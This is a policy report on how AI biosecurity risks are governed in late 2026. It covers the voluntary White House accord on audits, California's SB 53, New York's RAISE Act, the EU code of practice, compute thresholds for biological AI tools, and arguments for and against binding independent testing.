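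Even a thorough test of a model leaves out much of what a company promises in its framework. An audit of the company would check whether the classifiers were running, who could copy the weights, and whether managers overruled the safety team. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), argued for rigorous third-party assessment of this kind at the leading companies.

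Eight months later, on 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to something similar, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the accord's contents as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Panjabi notes that the controls should cover biosecurity, among other risks.

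The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that deadlines followed in December, after the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

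Auditors will start work before external standards exist. Without those standards, they can check only whether a company follows its own rules, not whether the rules are strict enough. Checking compliance would still be very useful, since no outsider can confirm it today. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Accountants work under the same arrangement, but they check a client's books against rules that the client did not write, and they can lose their licence for a dishonest opinion.

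So far the accord is only a promise to accept audits, because the auditors have not begun work. It includes no university group or Chinese developer. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### What the law requires on biological risk

As of 4 November 2026, no US federal statute set general rules for private AI systems, according to 張 (2026) in the Taiwanese news article *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. But three states have passed laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois' SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration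 Portal* (2026).

Legal duties of this kind either require a developer to follow a plan it wrote itself or set a standard it must meet whatever its plan says.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | The developer's own plan | What the rule itself fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Signatories of the code write a safety framework and apply it | A duty to assess and reduce serious risks, which the European Commission can enforce |
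| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers publish a framework and must comply with it | The scale of harm to plan for, and reporting deadlines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish a framework | The scale of harm to plan for, registration, and reports within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies set up controls, audits and board oversight | Nothing with legal force |

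The state laws cover biological weapons through their definition of catastrophic risk. New York's version, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One of the listed routes to such harm is expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. California uses a very similar definition. A company's framework therefore has to address biological risk, but neither law specifies which abilities are too dangerous, which filters to run, or how small the remaining risk must be.

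SB 53 still makes a developer's voluntary commitments partly enforceable. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to running classifiers against biological weapons, and it quietly turns them off to save money. Before 2026 it would have risked embarrassment, but now California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But if the developer first rewrites the framework and publishes its reasons, it may well stay within the law.

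Companies have a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is hard to prove that anyone has broken a vague promise. The Future of Life Institute found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

New York's law follows the same approach but creates more institutions to carry it out. A new office in the state's financial regulator registers large developers, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state research centre will evaluate advanced models independently and help review the frameworks. If the centre gets enough access, New York could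 have the check that the accord promises but does not yet provide.

The reporting duty is narrow. The incidents that Bot Mutiny lists include loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, where someone dies or is injured. Under such a definition, the five biological cases that Anthropic published would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt. Yet cases like these are the most useful for a government to learn about early. The reports will also be exempt from New York's public records law, so sensitive details will be protected but outside researchers will be unable to study them.

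The EU comes closest to setting a level of acceptable risk. Its code of practice requires every signatory to analyse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. The signatory proposes how much risk is acceptable and explains why. The Commission can disagree, which no American regulator can do under the state laws. How strict the level is will depend on how the Commission uses that power, and providers will find out case by case.

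None of these laws does much about biological AI tools. New York's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Epoch AI found that the largest biology-specific training runs for which estimates were possible used about 10²⁴, a hundredth of the New York threshold and a tenth of the European one. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that lowering the thresholds would not necessarily help, because nobody knows how well computing power predicts the danger of such a tool. Language models could also fall below the thresholds if developers learn to train capable ones with less computing power.

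Other rules don't fill the gap. Manlangit and colleagues reviewed 14 American and four British policies that might apply to AI-designed proteins and found none with an enforceable requirement that takes effect before someone orders or makes physical material. They did the work at a hackathon without independent legal review, so a specialist might find an exception. But the overall finding is consistent with how these policies developed, around listed pathogens and laboratory work.

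### The case for binding rules

*AI and biosecurity*, the 2024 paper by Bloomfield and colleagues, contains the most detailed proposal to close the gap. They point out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary ethics alone to protect people in medical trials or to keep live Ebola virus contained. They argue that voluntary assessment will not be enough for biological models either, because academics face pressure to publish quickly, model developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and no standard method of assessment exists. Later statements by the Rosetta scientists and by Pannu and colleagues support the last two reasons.

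Their remedy is to give a federal agency the power to require an independent evaluation before release and to impose safeguards if necessary. This would apply only to models trained on very large amounts of biological data with more than about 10²⁶ operations, and to models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data, such as new results linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that no models yet fall into the first class, except perhaps some general-purpose ones. In practice, the proposal would depend on how officials defined sensitive data, which may be why some of the same researchers later developed the five data levels.

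The paper calls for standardised tests, automated as far as possible, with thresholds fixed in advance and a presumption in favour of openness. Where a realistic test would be dangerous, evaluators could use a harmless stand-in. They would also have to consider what others might do with published weights. For example, the developers of the first Evo model left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, but within weeks of its release other scientists had retrained it on a benign family of human viruses.

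Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover companies as well as grant recipients, which would avoid the gap in the NIH guidelines. They also argue that the United States is a good place to start. Of the 59 publications on biological models they examined, 58% had an American author, as did 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing. Zakaria traces the 57 leading tools to 24 countries, which weakens the case for starting there. A purely American rule would still reach many important developers, but the rest could carry on as before.

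Panjabi approaches the problem from the government's side. In October 2026 he turned his call for triggers agreed in advance into three pairs of event and response:

- If someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement, that calls for independent testing of models before release.
- If an AI-generated sequence of concern turns up in an order to a DNA maker or in an automated laboratory, that calls for ways to mark and trace the output of design tools.
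- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, that calls for wider screening by DNA makers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

Panjabi's first pair bears most on developers. He specifies that the evidence should come from independent evaluators and not from voluntary disclosures, because a government that waits for companies to disclose will learn only what they choose to tell it. The trigger is hard to recognise, since even the laboratory trial of 2025 was too small to settle nearly the same question. Independent testing would therefore have to start before the trigger occurred, or nobody would know that it had.

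A RAND report of August 2026 spreads the responsibility more widely. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, describes its nine measures, which aim to control access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. The report treats public-health preparedness as deterrence, reasoning that an attack achieves less against a society that can contain it. The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. She worries more about open tools and data from universities than about those of drug companies, which are already private, and she wants tiers of access to the most sensitive data. Some of this would need legislation, but funders could introduce much of it through the terms of their grants.

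In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a long study published that month by Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities once confined to state weapons programmes are becoming available to new groups. They treat general-purpose models as one part of prevention, alongside biological data, biological AI tools, and the regulation of DNA synthesis and laboratories. An appendix covers liability for the biological risks of AI models. Liability would let each developer choose its own safeguards but make it pay if they failed. This approach suits a fast-moving field, but not a harm as large as a pandemic.

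### What a rule could get wrong

The main objection to acting now is that nobody yet knows which practices work. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't help, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

A detailed rule could have gone wrong quickly. Claude overtook specialists on SecureBio's virology test within a year. A law passed before then might have banned any model that beat the specialists, and such a ban would now forbid many models that run safely behind filters. Anthropic has also had to rewrite its upper biological threshold, a correction that would have taken a legislature much longer.

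This is a strong argument against writing particular tests and scores into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring independent testing. The duty to test can stay the same for years if an agency has the power to update the method. *AI and biosecurity* asks for regulators to have "sufficient, although not unlimited" flexibility for this reason. Companies have been reluctant to accept even a general requirement of this kind. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise to halt a release automatically if a model had not passed independent safety tests.

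The other serious objection is the cost of compliance. Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, and few of their laboratories have a lawyer or compliance officer available. New York avoids this burden by exempting accredited universities in the state, but the exemption would also cover a dangerous model if one of them built it.

A narrow rule avoids most of the burden. Suppose an evaluation takes 80 hours of a scientist's time. Evaluating all of the roughly 1,170 biological tools in Epoch AI's database would take about 94,000 hours, or 47 working years, nearly all of it spent on tools that could not hurt anyone. Evaluating only the 13 Red tools in the Global Risk Index would take about 1,040 hours, or half a working year, which a single funder could easily pay for.

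Someone would still have to identify the 13 tools among the thousand. RAND is developing a calculator that estimates a tool's risk from its features and the developer's release plans. It is meant as guidance and will not certify that a tool is safe, but it could do the first sorting in minutes if developers answered honestly. A regulator could then spot-check the answers and fully evaluate only the few tools that appeared to need it.
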